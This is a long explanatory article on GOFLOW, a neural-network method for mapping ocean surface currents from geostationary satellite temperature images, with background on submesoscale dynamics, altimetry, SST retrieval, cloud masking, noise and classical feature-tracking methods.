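# GOFLOW: mapping ocean currents from weather satellite images with AI

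## What GOFLOW measures and why small ocean currents are hard to see

GOFLOW (Geostationary Ocean Flow) maps currents at the surface of the ocean using thermal images from the weather satellite GOES-East. The satellite is geostationary, meaning it stays above one point on the equator, so it can image the same part of the Atlantic every few minutes. GOFLOW uses sea surface temperature (SST), the temperature of the top of the ocean as estimated from infrared radiation. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* (2025), a data record for the method, describes a neural network that takes in three SST maps, one hour apart, and returns the current at the middle hour. Currents shift and stretch warm and cold patches of water, and the network has learned from a computer simulation of the ocean which currents go with which changes in these patches.

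The satellite measures temperature, and GOFLOW infers the current from it. *Generative data assimilation highlights fronts as key regulators of ocean energy cascade* (Martin, Manucharyan and Klein, 2026) lists the lack of direct current measurements from space among the main obstacles to studying small-scale ocean flow. GOFLOW does not provide direct measurements, but it gives detailed hourly estimates wherever the sky is clear.

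Luc Lenain, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography at the University of California San Diego, had the idea in 2023 while looking at GOES-East images. He developed it with Kaushik Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, Roy Barkan of Tel Aviv University and Nick Pizzo of the University of Rhode Island. They posted their code and the trained network in August 2025 as *Codebase for training GOFLOW* (2025). The paper, *An unprecedented view of ocean currents from geostationary satellites*, appeared in *Nature Geoscience* on 13 April 2026, according to the citation in SciTechDaily. The US Office of Naval Research, NASA and the European Research Council funded the work, according to the University of Rhode Island's *New satellite-based AI approach reveals ocean currents in unprecedented detail* (2026).

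The universities differ slightly on who led the work. Rhode Island names Lenain and Srinivasan as co-leaders, while Tel Aviv University's *Seeing the Ocean Like Never Before* presents Barkan as the leader and GOFLOW as a Tel Aviv development. The paper lists Lenain first and Srinivasan second, which fits the Rhode Island version better.

### Mesoscale and submesoscale

Oceanographers sort currents by size. Mesoscale motions are roughly 50 to 300 km across and last weeks to months. Most are eddies, which are large, slow whirls of water. *Wide-swath satellite altimetry unveils global submesoscale ocean dynamics* (Archer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 80% for their share of the ocean's kinetic energy. Submesoscale motions are roughly 1 to 50 km across and change within hours to days. They include small eddies, thin filaments of warm or cold water, and fronts, the narrow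 boundaries where waters of different density meet.

The limits are conventions that vary between authors. Archer and colleagues extend the submesoscale up to 100 km, while others stop at 10 km. The exact number matters less than the fact that small motions move water up and down, which large ones do poorly.

Nearly all the ocean's motion is sideways, and heat, carbon and nutrients pass between the surface and the deeper water only where water rises or sinks. Inside a mesoscale eddy, water rises or sinks by about a metre a day, according to *Warm rings in mesoscale eddies in a cold straining ocean*. It can move vertically much faster at fronts. In April 2016 a Chinese research ship crossed an exceptionally sharp front east of Japan, where cold subarctic water meets warm water from the south. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Observations reveal vertical transport induced by submesoscale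 front*, report that the temperature fell from 14 °C to 2 °C within 2 km. From the temperatures, salinities and currents recorded on board, they calculated vertical speeds of up to 170 m a day, upward on the warm side and downward on the cold side. The upward flow of heat peaked at 1,400 watts per square metre, about three times what a climate model with a grid of a tenth of a degree produced for the same region.

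That was one extreme front, so it gives an idea of how strong the exchange can get but little idea of the average. More generally, Archer and colleagues cite earlier work in which submesoscale eddies carry 5 to 10 times as much heat upward as mesoscale eddies do. *Lagrangian study of dispersion and transport by submesoscale currents* (2020) lists carbon among the things that submesoscale flow carries down from the surface into the interior.

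The evidence that submesoscale currents supply nutrients is weaker. *The influence of geostrophic strain on oceanic ageostrophic motion and surface chlorophyll* reports that plankton in the sunlit layer use more nutrients than known processes seem to bring up, with mesoscale eddies supplying only 20–30% of the yearly requirement. It suggests submesoscale motion as a possible source of the rest. Lévy, Franks and Smith (2018) doubt this in *The role of submesoscale currents in structuring marine ecosystems*. Early model studies found that fronts could supply 20–50% of the total, but those studies looked at long-lived fronts that reach unusually deep. Ordinary submesoscale motions are strongest in winter, when plankton may be short of light anyway, and they tend to stir only the well-mixed top layer, not the nutrient-rich water beneath. Settling the question would require maps of ordinary fronts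 through whole seasons, but researchers mostly send ships to fronts they can predict.

These features are hard to see largely because they are narrow. Martin and colleagues reconstructed the currents south of Africa using several kinds of satellite data and a model trained on a simulation. Zones where the surface water converged strongly covered only 1.7% of the area but accounted for 28% of the energy passing from currents about 5 km across to smaller ones. An instrument that blurs these zones into their surroundings misses that share of the transfer.

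### Vorticity, divergence and strain

A map of currents gives the eastward speed, *u*, and the northward speed, *v*, at each point. The exchange with deeper water, though, depends on how *u* and *v* change from one place to the next. Three quantities describe these changes, where *x* is distance eastward and *y* is distance northward.

Vorticity is the rate at which the current rotates the water:

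ζ = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

If the northward current is stronger on the east side of a small drifting raft than on its west side, the raft turns counterclockwise, and the vorticity is positive.

Divergence is the rate at which the current spreads the water out:

δ = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y

Divergence describes how a ring of corks floating on the surface would widen or shrink. Where divergence is positive, the ring widens and water must rise from below to fill it. Negative divergence, called convergence, shrinks the ring and forces the surplus water down.

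Strain is the rate at which the current deforms the water without changing its area or turning it:

σ = √( (∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² + (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)² )

Under pure strain, the ring of corks becomes a longer and longer ellipse. If one half of the ring starts warm and the other half cold, the stretching can squeeze the two together until a gradual change in temperature becomes a front.

Vorticity, divergence and strain are rates, in units of "per second", and are much harder to get right than the current itself because they depend on differences between neighbouring points. If a map's errors differ by 0.05 m/s between two points 2 km apart, the discrepancy would go unnoticed on a chart of the Gulf Stream, which runs many times faster. But it amounts to an error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per second (0.05 divided by 2,000), about half the strongest divergence anywhere in the reconstructions by Martin and colleagues.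 Vorticity and strain reached roughly six times the strongest divergence, so they stand out from the noise more easily. GOFLOW's data record includes all three quantities for the Gulf Stream region, but divergence deserves less trust than the other two.

### Reading currents from the height of the sea

Until now most satellite maps of currents have come from altimetry, in which a satellite's radar measures the height of the sea surface. The sea is not level even after the waves and tides are averaged away. It has broad hills and hollows up to a metre or so high, and water would simply run down their slopes if the Earth did not rotate. Because it does, the Coriolis effect turns moving water to the right in the northern hemisphere, until the water flows along the slope with the pressure pushing it one way and the Coriolis effect the other. A current in which these two exactly cancel is geostrophic.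 Where η is the height of the surface and *g* the acceleration of gravity, its two components are

u = −(g/f) ∂η/∂y  and  v = (g/f) ∂η/∂x

The Coriolis parameter *f* measures how strongly the Earth's rotation acts at a given latitude. It equals 2Ω sin(latitude), where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation, 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ per second. At 38°N, about where the Gulf Stream heads into the open Atlantic, *f* is 9 × 10⁻⁵ per second. A geostrophic current of 0.5 m/s there requires a sea-surface slope of only 4.6 mm per kilometre. The resulting height difference is 46 cm across 100 km, which a satellite radar can easily measure, but only 2.3 cm across 5 km.

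The small height is an engineering problem, and better radars can reduce it. There is also a problem of physics. The formula leaves out the force that water needs in order to speed up, slow down or go round a bend, and this is harmless only while that force is small next to the Coriolis force. The ratio of the two is the Rossby number,

Ro = U/(fL)

where *U* is a typical speed and *L* the distance over which the current changes. Take the same 0.5 m/s at 38°N. The Coriolis acceleration, *fU*, is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² whatever the size of the current. The acceleration from changes along the path is about U²/L. For a current 100 km across this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², the Rossby number is 0.06, and geostrophy is a good approximation. At 5 km it is 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². The Rossby number is now 1.1, and the formula has dropped a term as large as the one it kept.

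Vorticity divided by *f* gives much the same measure at each point, and it can define the submesoscale without using kilometres. *A conservation theorem for the f plane* (2021) defines the submesoscale as the regime where vorticity is comparable to *f*. At the mesoscale, vorticity is typically about a tenth of *f*.

An eddy off South Africa shows how large the error can be. Archer and colleagues found it in radar data from 2023. It was cold and about 15 km in radius, with a dip in the sea surface at its centre. The geostrophic formula gave a speed of about 1 m/s. But water moving in a circle needs a net inward force, so the inward pressure force must exceed the outward Coriolis force, which requires the water to move more slowly than the formula predicts. Accounting for the curvature lowered the estimate to roughly 0.5 m/s. The eddy's Rossby number was about 0.6, so the geostrophic estimate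 can be off by a factor of two even when that number is well below 1.

Correcting for curvature works for a neat round eddy but less well for a ragged front, and it cannot help where the slope of the sea surface is unrelated to a steady current. Internal waves, which travel along the density layers inside the ocean, also raise and lower the surface. In the Andaman Sea, Archer and colleagues measured a train of them 20 cm high and 5 km from crest to crest. The geostrophic formula would turn these into a current of 12 m/s, faster than any in the open ocean. The scale below which such waves dominate varies by place. Qiu, Nakano and colleagues (2017), in *Submesoscale transition from geostrophic flows to internal waves in the northwestern Pacific*, used twelve years of current measurements from ships to find it. It could lie below 15 km in the eddy-filled Kuroshio, the Pacific's counterpart of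 the Gulf Stream, but was above 200 km in the calmer North Equatorial Current.

Geostrophy still works reasonably well for its main use. Yaradoddi, Wang and Serghine (2026), in *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity*, tested it in a simulated ocean southwest of Africa, where they knew the true current at every point. Geostrophy accounted for 90% of the variation in velocity about 50 m down. It did a good deal worse on vorticity, where its correlation with the true values was 0.75, partly because calculating vorticity means taking differences of differences in sea height, which amplifies tides and other small bumps.

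Geostrophy gives no information about divergence. If *f* is held constant, the terms in the formula for δ cancel exactly when the two geostrophic components are substituted, whatever the shape of the sea surface. A geostrophic map can show an eddy turning and a filament stretching, but it cannot show convergence, and so cannot indicate where water sinks. Tel Aviv University therefore emphasizes GOFLOW's divergence maps, calling them the first direct satellite-based measurements of the quantity. "Direct" is generous, because a network infers the divergence from temperature. These estimates can be wrong, but they are still more useful than geostrophy for this purpose.

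### What the older instruments cover

A conventional altimeter measures height only along the line directly beneath it, and it returns to the same line after about 10 days. To make a map, data centres merge the tracks of several satellites and fill in the gaps. Archer and colleagues estimate that the standard merged product resolves features of about 150 km and 15 days. Its grid is much finer, as is often the case with such maps. PacIOOS's *Geostrophic Sea Surface Velocity* maps, for example, have a value about every 20 km, based on heights gathered over 10 days, but this spacing is a poor guide to the size of the smallest real current they show. The South African eddy, which was 30 km across, did not appear on the merged map.

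SWOT (Surface Water and Ocean Topography), a US-French satellite launched in December 2022, was a large step forward. Its radar covers a strip 120 km wide and detects differences in sea-surface height at a scale of about a kilometre. Converting height into velocity loses some of that detail, so the smallest eddies whose currents it can resolve are about 8.5 km across. A larger limitation is how infrequently it observes each place. For some months in 2023 SWOT passed over the same places daily, but it then moved to an orbit that repeats every 21 days, which NASA describes as a balance between global coverage and frequent sampling.

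Small currents can change a lot in the 21 days between SWOT's regular visits. Water moving at 0.5 m/s crosses 5 km in under three hours. Archer and colleagues compared two SWOT passes over one small eddy in the Kuroshio region, 10.8 hours apart, and found that its vorticity had changed by about a tenth. By the next regular visit, such an eddy may have merged with a neighbour or disappeared. SWOT therefore gives excellent single pictures but no record of what happened between them. Those pictures also still show sea surface height, so the problems with waves and balance remain.

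Instruments nearer the water can follow faster changes. Coastal radar stations measure currents many times a day from radio echoes off the sea surface, but only within reach of the shore. Ships can go anywhere, and one with an acoustic Doppler current profiler (ADCP), which measures currents below the hull from sound echoes, records the flow at many depths at once, but only along its path. The crossing of the sharp front east of Japan covered a line of about 33 km and took about 22 hours, including sampling. Zhu and colleagues could treat the result as a single picture because the front barely changed during that time. If it had changed within half a day, the record would have mixed differences between places with changes over time.

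Scientists can measure currents by tracking drifting buoys, which are cheap enough to release in large numbers but still cover the sea sparsely. *GulfFlow* (Lilly and Pérez-Brunius, 2020) pooled 3,761 buoy tracks from 27 years, or about 140 a year, to make a gridded current product for the Gulf of Mexico alone. That is enough to map average currents, but far too few to map the currents on a given afternoon. Yaradoddi and colleagues point out that buoys also sample some regions and kinds of flow much more than others, and that wind and waves, as well as the current, can push them along.

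Vertical mixing depends on features that can be less than 10 km wide and change within hours, according to the University of Rhode Island. No instrument in this list covers a wide stretch of ocean in that much detail that often, but weather satellites come closer than any of them. GOES-East images the whole Gulf Stream region many times a day, and fronts and eddies appear in its pictures as bands and curls of warmer and colder water. However, it was built to observe weather, and the signal from the sea must pass through the atmosphere, where clouds often block it.

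## Getting usable temperature images from a weather satellite

GOES-East is an orbital position that NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, fills with a new satellite every few years. GOES-16 held it from December 2017 (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *Radiometric Quality Assessment of GOES-16 ABI L1b Images*) until GOES-19 replaced it on 7 April 2025 (NOAA, *GOES-19 Operational Declaration as GOES-East*, 2025). GOFLOW's published satellite example dates from 2023, so its images came from GOES-16. Today's GOES-East images come from GOES-19, which carries another copy of the same instrument and sits above the equator at 75.2°W (NOAA, *GOES-19 Post-Launch Testing and Transition to Operations*).

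The instrument, the Advanced Baseline Imager, records 16 bands of visible and infrared light. Ten are infrared, and five of those are suitable for measuring SST. NOAA's *GOES-16 ABI spectral attributes* lists their centres as 3.90, 8.44, 10.33, 11.21 and 12.29 micrometres (µm). Air is fairly transparent at these wavelengths, so much of the radiation leaving the sea reaches the satellite. In the other five infrared bands, water vapour, ozone or carbon dioxide absorbs strongly, which is useful to forecasters but blocks radiation from the sea.

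Infrared pixels are 2 km across directly below the satellite, but larger over the Gulf Stream, which the satellite views at a slant. At 38°N, 70°W, the line of sight is about 44° from the vertical, and simple geometry gives a pixel of about 2.1 km east to west and 2.9 km north to south. A feature must span at least two pixels, and in practice more, to show up, so the images can't resolve the smallest submesoscale motions. Microwave sensors on other satellites can measure SST through cloud, but the merged microwave maps that Martin and colleagues used have a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km north to south.

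The imager scans the whole visible face of the Earth every 10 minutes, and a smaller area around the United States, including much of the Gulf Stream, every 5 minutes. GOFLOW needs only three maps an hour apart, so many spare images are left for reducing noise or finding moments when clouds have moved away.

### From radiation to temperature

The imager's detectors produce electrical signals. To turn these into amounts of radiation, the imager regularly views a warm target of known temperature on board and then empty space, which together fix how strongly each detector responds. The next step is to convert radiation into brightness temperature, the temperature a perfect emitter would need to give the same radiation. Planck's law relates the two:

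T_b = c₂ / (λ ln(1 + c₁/(λ⁵L)))

Here *L* is the radiation received per unit of wavelength, λ is the wavelength, and c₁ and c₂ are physical constants. At 10.33 µm, a perfect emitter at 20 °C gives off 8.83 watts per square metre per steradian per micrometre. If only 8.50 reaches the satellite, the brightness temperature is 17.7 °C, so losing less than 4% of the radiation lowers the reading by 2.3 °C. Small temperature differences are hard to measure because a 0.1 °C difference changes the radiation by only about 0.16%.

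Water vapour causes most of the loss. It absorbs some of the sea's radiation and emits its own, but it usually emits less than it absorbs because the air is colder than the water. NOAA describes the same effect in the bands it uses to map moisture, where humid air appears as a low temperature. The satellite's slanting view increases the loss, because radiation from the Gulf Stream passes through about 1.4 times as much air as it would on a vertical path.

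The bands differ in how much they lose, and this makes a correction possible. Vapour absorbs more at 12.29 µm, which NOAA labels the "dirty" window, than at 11.21 µm. The gap between the two brightness temperatures therefore indicates how much vapour lies in the way. A simple correction is

SST = T₁₁ + a(T₁₁ − T₁₂)

where T₁₁ and T₁₂ are the brightness temperatures in the two bands. Suppose they are 18.0 °C and 17.2 °C, and the weight *a* is 2.5, a typical value. The estimated SST is then 20.0 °C. NOAA uses more elaborate formulas of this type for Himawari-9, a Japanese weather satellite with a very similar imager, with one formula for the day and another for the night.

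Australia's Bureau of Meteorology takes a different approach, which Govekar, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Himawari-8 Sea Surface Temperature Products from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology*, set out in detail. They start from an expected SST and a weather model's temperature and humidity at each height. A second model calculates the brightness temperatures the satellite should record under those conditions. They then adjust the expected SST according to the mismatch with the real measurements. With a single band, and with 1 K of SST producing 1 K of brightness temperature, the method reduces to

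estimate = expected SST + w × (measured − calculated brightness temperature)

w = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₑ²)

where σₐ is the uncertainty of the expected SST and σₑ that of the measurement and calculation together. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.) The choice of σₐ matters a great deal for fronts. If both uncertainties are 1 K, *w* is 0.5. Water that is really 2 K colder than expected then comes out only 1 K colder, and the front at its edge loses half its strength. The expected SST is usually good to within 1 K, so that choice would give the smallest error on average. But it can be further out near fronts, and Govekar and colleagues therefore set σₐ to 5 K. In the same example *w* rises to 0.96 and the front keeps nearly all its contrast, in return for a little more noise everywhere.

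Compared with thermometers in the water, the corrected satellite temperatures were on average 0.2 K too cold by day and 0.1 K too cold by night, with a scatter of 0.4–0.7 K. The scatter is several times the temperature change a current usually causes in an hour, but the problem for GOFLOW is smaller than this suggests, because an error that affects neighbouring pixels equally, or persists from one hour to the next, leaves the temperature pattern and its movement intact.

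### The skin of the sea and the afternoon sun

Water absorbs infrared radiation so strongly that only radiation from the top of the sea escapes. Govekar and colleagues put the depth at about 10 µm. This surface skin is usually a few tenths of a degree colder than the water just beneath because it loses heat to the air. If this difference were the same everywhere, it would not harm a map of currents. The method works because wind and waves normally keep the top few metres well mixed, so the skin shows the same fronts as the water below.

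On calm, sunny days, the mixing weakens and the sun heats a thin layer of water at the surface. In rare cases this layer warms by 7 K. If that happened over six hours, the surface would warm by more than 1 K an hour without any current. A patch sheltered from the wind heats faster than its surroundings, and its edge can resemble a front. When the wind shifts, the edge moves, and a method that attributes this movement to a current will calculate a flow that does not exist. The warm layer can also hide real features, for instance by covering both sides of a front.

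Using only night images would avoid most of this and allow use of the 3.90 µm band, which reflected sunlight contaminates during the day. But it would also discard about half the record, including the daily cycle that hourly images can otherwise show well.

### When a front looks like a cloud

Infrared from the sea does not get through thick cloud, so every SST product needs a cloud mask, the set of pixels rejected because cloud appears to hide the sea. The Bureau's method assigns each pixel a probability of being clear, using Bayes' theorem:

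P(clear | y) = P(y | clear) P(clear) / [P(y | clear) P(clear) + P(y | cloud) P(cloud)]

Here *y* stands for the measurements, and all the terms also depend on the expected weather and SST. Suppose clear sky and cloud start out equally likely, and the measured values are ten times as common under cloud as under clear sky. The pixel then has a 1 in 11 chance of being clear, so the mask will probably reject it.

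Cloud tends to be patchier than open sea, so one of the measurements is texture, calculated as the standard deviation of brightness temperature in a box of three by three pixels. Over a gentle gradient of 0.1 K per km, with pixels 2 km apart, the standard deviation is 0.16 K. If a sharp front crosses the box and makes one column of pixels 2 K colder than the other two, it is 0.94 K. The texture test alone cannot distinguish such a front from the edge of a cloud.

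Cold eddies can be mistaken for cloud, which is usually colder than the sea, so a pixel much colder than expected is suspect. The Bureau takes the expected temperature, or background SST, from a daily map with cells a quarter of a degree wide. The South African eddy that Archer and colleagues found, at 30 km across, would cover about one cell and could easily be missing from the map. The method allows for an error of 1.2 K in the background SST at this stage, and an eddy 4 K colder would exceed that by a factor of more than three.

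Govekar and colleagues do not report that their mask deletes fronts, and they cite evidence that the Bayesian approach makes fewer mistakes in both directions than fixed thresholds do. But Martin and colleagues write that the mask in a finished SST product from Meteosat, Europe's geostationary satellite, "appears to sometimes artificially mask out" mesoscale eddies and submesoscale fronts. They do not say how often. Even a low rate would matter for GOFLOW, because the missing pixels would be concentrated at the fronts it is meant to map, and a survey based on the remaining pixels would make the ocean look calmer than it is.

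### Finished products and lower-level data

Users can avoid someone else's mask by starting from less processed data, as Martin and colleagues say Lenain's team did. Martin's team kept the finished Meteosat product for its atmospheric and sensor corrections. They then combined its hourly values into 12-hour averages, rejecting any point with fewer than three good observations. Water moving at 0.5 m/s travels almost 22 km in 12 hours, so those averages blur small moving fronts. That was acceptable for a model trained on 12-hour averages, but GOFLOW depends on changes within a single hour.

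Lower-level data also require a new cloud mask, and a looser mask keeps more fronts but lets more cloud through. Feeding uncorrected brightness temperatures into the network has a further drawback, because humid air weakens temperature contrasts as well as lowering the temperatures themselves. If the air transmits 70% of the sea's radiation, a 1 K front appears as a front of roughly 0.7 K, whereas GOFLOW was trained on simulated fronts at full strength.

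It is not clear exactly which data GOFLOW used. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* calls the input a "geostationary satellite SST product", and *Codebase for training GOFLOW* also refers to SST, but neither describes the cloud mask or the atmospheric correction. These descriptions can fit with Martin and colleagues' account, because some products contain both levels of data. NOAA's Himawari files, for example, include SST, brightness temperatures and a cloud mask, and users may ignore the mask and make their own. Lenain's team could have done something similar with GOES-East, keeping the SST values and replacing only the mask. Anyone reproducing their maps would need to know which data they used, because the choice affects which fronts appear.

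### How large the signal is

A current of 0.5 m/s moves water 1.8 km in an hour. If it flows straight across a temperature gradient of 0.1 K per km, the temperature at a fixed pixel changes by 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 K in that hour. A method has to work out the current from this change.

NOAA required the imager's random noise to be no more than 0.1 K in nearly all its infrared bands. Wang and colleagues found that the noise in GOES-16 was stable during its first year or so in orbit and stayed well below the limit. 0.1 K is therefore a cautious estimate of the noise in one image. Subtracting one image from another combines the noise of both, giving 0.1 × √2 = 0.14 K, and the signal is only 1.3 times as large as that.

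Averaging images divides the random noise by the square root of the number of images. The figures below are for a new image every 5 minutes.

| Images in each average | Time from first to last | Noise in the hourly change | Signal divided by noise | Distance the water moves meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 0.14 K | 1.3 | 0 km |
| 4 | 15 min | 0.07 K | 2.5 | 0.45 km |
| 12 | 55 min | 0.04 K | 4.4 | 1.65 km |

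Averaging four images works well here because it halves the noise while the water moves much less than a pixel. With twelve, the blur is most of a pixel wide. In the core of the Gulf Stream, where the current can reach 2 m/s, the blur would be 6.6 km, enough to smear out the narrow fronts GOFLOW is supposed to capture. Averaging over a longer period also gives clouds time to move away. Govekar and colleagues found that 4-hour composites covered about 10% more of their region than 1-hour ones, and whole-night composites about 25% more.

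The atmospheric correction amplifies the noise. The two-band formula multiplies T₁₁ by 3.5 and T₁₂ by 2.5, so noise of 0.1 K in each becomes 0.43 K in the SST. The signal is then only 0.3 times the noise in a single pair of images, and each average must include twelve images to raise the ratio to about 1. Smoothing the difference between the bands before adding it to T₁₁ can partly remedy this, because vapour generally varies over longer distances than ocean fronts do.

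These ratios are for a single pixel. A front spans many pixels, and any method that turns displacement into velocity can combine them, so a useful estimate is possible even where single pixels are noisy. Combining pixels loses detail, just as averaging over time does.

### Faults that averaging does not remove

Thin cloud is probably the most troublesome, because even a little has a large effect. A cloud at −30 °C that blocks just 0.5% of the radiation from a 20 °C sea lowers the brightness temperature by 0.19 K, slightly more than the signal in the example. A cloud drifting at 10 m/s also covers 36 km in an hour, so if it goes undetected it can produce a false current far stronger than any real one, or a patch of meaningless velocities. A series of images helps reveal the cloud, since few ocean features travel that fast.

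Misaligned images cause a subtler error. If one image is shifted by 1 km relative to another taken an hour later, the whole sea appears to move at 0.28 m/s. A uniform shift adds about the same velocity everywhere, so it has little effect on vorticity or divergence, but a shift that varies across the image distorts both. Coastlines are a good check on alignment because they should stay in the same place from one image to the next.

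A badly calibrated detector leaves a stripe across the image, which can look like a long, straight front. Wang and colleagues traced stripes in the 11.21 µm band of GOES-16 to three detectors with a wrong calibration setting. Another detector had the same fault at 12.29 µm. Changing the settings removed the stripes in tests, and the team sent the correction for use in routine processing years before GOFLOW's 2023 images. GOES-19 has its own detectors, which need to be checked separately.

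Some regions have almost no temperature contrast. Where the gradient is 0.01 K per km, the same current changes a pixel's temperature by 0.018 K in an hour, less than half the noise that remains after averaging twelve images. The temperatures there give hardly any information about the current, even when the sky is clear and the imager is working properly. A neural network still returns a velocity in these regions, so its map needs to show where the contrast was too weak to support one.

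## Tracking temperature patterns without a neural network

Oceanographers began calculating currents from satellite temperature images in the 1980s. The physics behind their methods is an equation for the temperature of the well-mixed layer at the top of the sea, which Isern-Fontanet, Ballabrera-Poy and colleagues (2017), in *Remote sensing of ocean surface currents*, give in essentially this form:

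∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂x + v ∂T/∂y = Q/(ρcH) + κ∇²T − wₑ(T − T_d)/H

The first term is the rate at which the temperature *T* changes at a fixed point. The next two describe transport, in which the current replaces the water at that point with warmer or colder water from nearby. The terms on the right represent processes that change the temperature of the water itself. *Q* is the heat entering through the surface, which warms a layer of depth *H*, density ρ and specific heat *c*. κ measures how strongly sideways mixing smooths temperature contrasts. The last term applies when the layer deepens at speed wₑ and takes in water of temperature T_d from below.

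Many tracking methods set the whole right-hand side to zero and so attribute every temperature change to the current. This is usually reasonable over a few hours. If 500 watts per square metre of sunlight warms a layer 20 m deep, the temperature rises by only about 0.02 K in an hour. The assumption fails on calm, sunny days, when the heat stays in a thin layer at the surface.

### Why one equation cannot give two components

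Even with the right-hand side at zero, the equation contains two unknowns, *u* and *v*. The images supply everything else. Suppose the sea gets warmer towards the east by 10⁻⁴ K per metre (0.1 K per km) and does not vary from north to south. At one pixel the temperature is falling by 5 × 10⁻⁵ K per second, or 0.18 K an hour. Since ∂T/∂y is zero, the term containing *v* drops out, leaving

u = −(∂T/∂t) / (∂T/∂x) = (5 × 10⁻⁵) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.5 m/s

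So the current has an eastward component of 0.5 m/s, which brings in colder water from the west. The northward component could be zero or 2 m/s and the image would look the same, because water moving along the front replaces water of the same temperature. Isern-Fontanet and colleagues call this the aperture problem. The name comes from looking at a moving stripe through a small hole, where only the motion across the stripe is visible.

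This is a serious gap because strong currents tend to run along fronts. If water moves at 2 m/s along a straight stretch of the Gulf Stream's edge while the edge drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s, the equation yields only the 0.1 m/s.

Real fronts bend, which helps to recover the other component. Suppose that a few kilometres away the temperature rises towards the north instead, also by 10⁻⁴ K per metre, and is falling by 2 × 10⁻⁵ K per second. That gives a northward component of 0.2 m/s. If the current is the same at both places, the two equations determine both of its components. But the current may well differ between them, and vorticity, divergence and strain are made up of such differences.

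Other solutions also depend on an added assumption. Isern-Fontanet and colleagues describe a 1989 method that looks for a current that fits the temperatures and has little vorticity or divergence. Because it pushes both quantities towards zero, it is poorly suited to finding places where water sinks. Another method starts from an altimeter's current and corrects only the part that the temperatures can determine. In the first example, if the altimeter gives 0.3 m/s eastward and 1 m/s northward, the correction changes the eastward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the northward speed at 1 m/s. The flow along the front then has only the altimeter's coarse detail.

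Chen (2010), in *A Global Optimal Solution With Higher Order Continuity*, treated the heating and mixing as a third unknown at every pixel. To make the problem solvable, he required all three unknowns to vary smoothly between control points spaced several pixels apart. This left far more pixels than unknowns, so he could find the best overall fit. In a simulated flow with eddies about 15 km across, the errors were smallest with control points about 11 pixels apart. Closer spacing left too few pixels to determine each value, while wider spacing smoothed away real detail. Chen also tried the method on two images of the sea off New York taken 3.4 hours apart. The result and coastal radar both showed a general southward flow, but they differed in places.

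### Maximum cross-correlation

A different approach is to follow recognizable patterns from one image to the next, as meteorologists already did with clouds. Emery, Thomas and colleagues (1986) applied this technique to sea temperature in *An objective method for computing advective surface velocities*. The technique, called maximum cross-correlation, became the standard one. It has four steps.

1. **Choose a window.** The program cuts a small square, the template, out of the first image. Emery and colleagues used 22 × 22 pixels. They worked with temperature gradients instead of the temperatures themselves, which makes fronts stand out.

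2. **Search the next image.** The program lays the template over a larger area of the second image and tries every possible shift. The search area in 1986 was 32 × 32 pixels, so the template could move up to five pixels in each direction. For a shift of *p* pixels east and *q* pixels north, the similarity is

   r(p,q) = (1/n) Σ [T₁(i,j) − T̄₁] [T₂(i+p, j+q) − T̄₂] / (σ₁σ₂)

   where the sum runs over the *n* pixels of the template, bars mark averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations in the two squares. A perfect match gives 1.

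3. **Take the best match.** The shift with the highest *r* is the displacement. Multiplying it by the pixel size and dividing by the time between images gives the velocity.

4. **Reject bad vectors.** Some shift always scores highest, even when the two squares have nothing to do with each other, so the program has to throw out unreliable results.

The formula subtracts the average from each square, so if the sun warms the whole area by half a degree, *r* stays the same. That makes the method less sensitive to heating than one that uses the temperature equation directly. The ambiguity along fronts remains, however. If the template contains only a straight front, every shift along it matches equally well, and noise determines which one is chosen.

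Warren, Quartly and colleagues (2016) used several checks for the last step in *Estimation of ocean surface currents from maximum cross correlation applied to GOCI*. To measure how high *r* can get by chance, they matched images taken six months apart, too long for any feature to survive. For maps of chlorophyll, the green pigment in plankton, 5% of these chance correlations were above 0.77, so they discarded any real match that scored lower. They also dropped vectors when more than a quarter of the pixels were missing, or when the best match lay at the edge of the search area. Each remaining vector had to agree with at least three of its neighbours to within 0.1 m/s. This rule catches many mistakes, but it can also remove a correct vector where the current changes sharply.

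The method assigns one velocity to a whole template, so it averages out any motion smaller than the template. It also tries only straight shifts, although eddies rotate the pattern and fronts stretch it. Emery's later report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Ocean surface currents computed from sequential infrared satellite images*, listed resolving rotation as a goal, but only for strong currents with clear temperature patterns, such as the Gulf Stream.

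### Slow currents and changing patterns

The simplest version of the method measures displacement in whole pixels. With 2 km pixels and images an hour apart, the slowest current it can measure is 2,000 m divided by 3,600 s, or 0.56 m/s, and the next possible value is 1.11 m/s. Using images six hours apart reduces the step between speeds to 0.09 m/s, but by then the pattern may have changed too much to recognize. Interpolating between pixels also makes the steps smaller, but it adds no new information about the sea.

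Heuzé, Carvajal and Eriksson measured this trade-off in a simulation with a 2 km grid, known currents, and no clouds or sensor noise (*Optimization of Sea Surface Current Retrieval Using a Maximum Cross-Correlation Technique*, 2017). They counted a vector as accurate if its speed was within 0.2 m/s and its direction within 45° of the true current. The table gives their results for a week in October 2016, with 20 km templates in the North Sea and 5 km templates in the slower, eddy-filled western Mediterranean.

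| Time between images | Smallest velocity step | Accurate vectors, North Sea | Accurate vectors, western Mediterranean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 0.56 m/s | 43% | 14% |
| 3 h | 0.19 m/s | 74% | 56% |
| 6 h | 0.09 m/s | 75% | 56% |
| 9 h | 0.06 m/s | 82% | 55% |
| 12 h | 0.05 m/s | 84% | 51% |

The percentages cover only places where the method returned a vector. In the Mediterranean it often returned none, because the water had not moved far enough. Overall, Heuzé and colleagues found that intervals of four to nine hours worked best. They note that heating and vertical mixing can no longer be ignored beyond 12 hours.

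Submesoscale currents can change substantially in four to nine hours, and Heuzé and colleagues expected the method to struggle at fronts and among eddies. A geostationary satellite's frequent images therefore help this method less than one might expect. They give it more chances to find two clear views a few hours apart, but because it matches whole pixels, it makes poor use of images only an hour apart unless the current is very fast.

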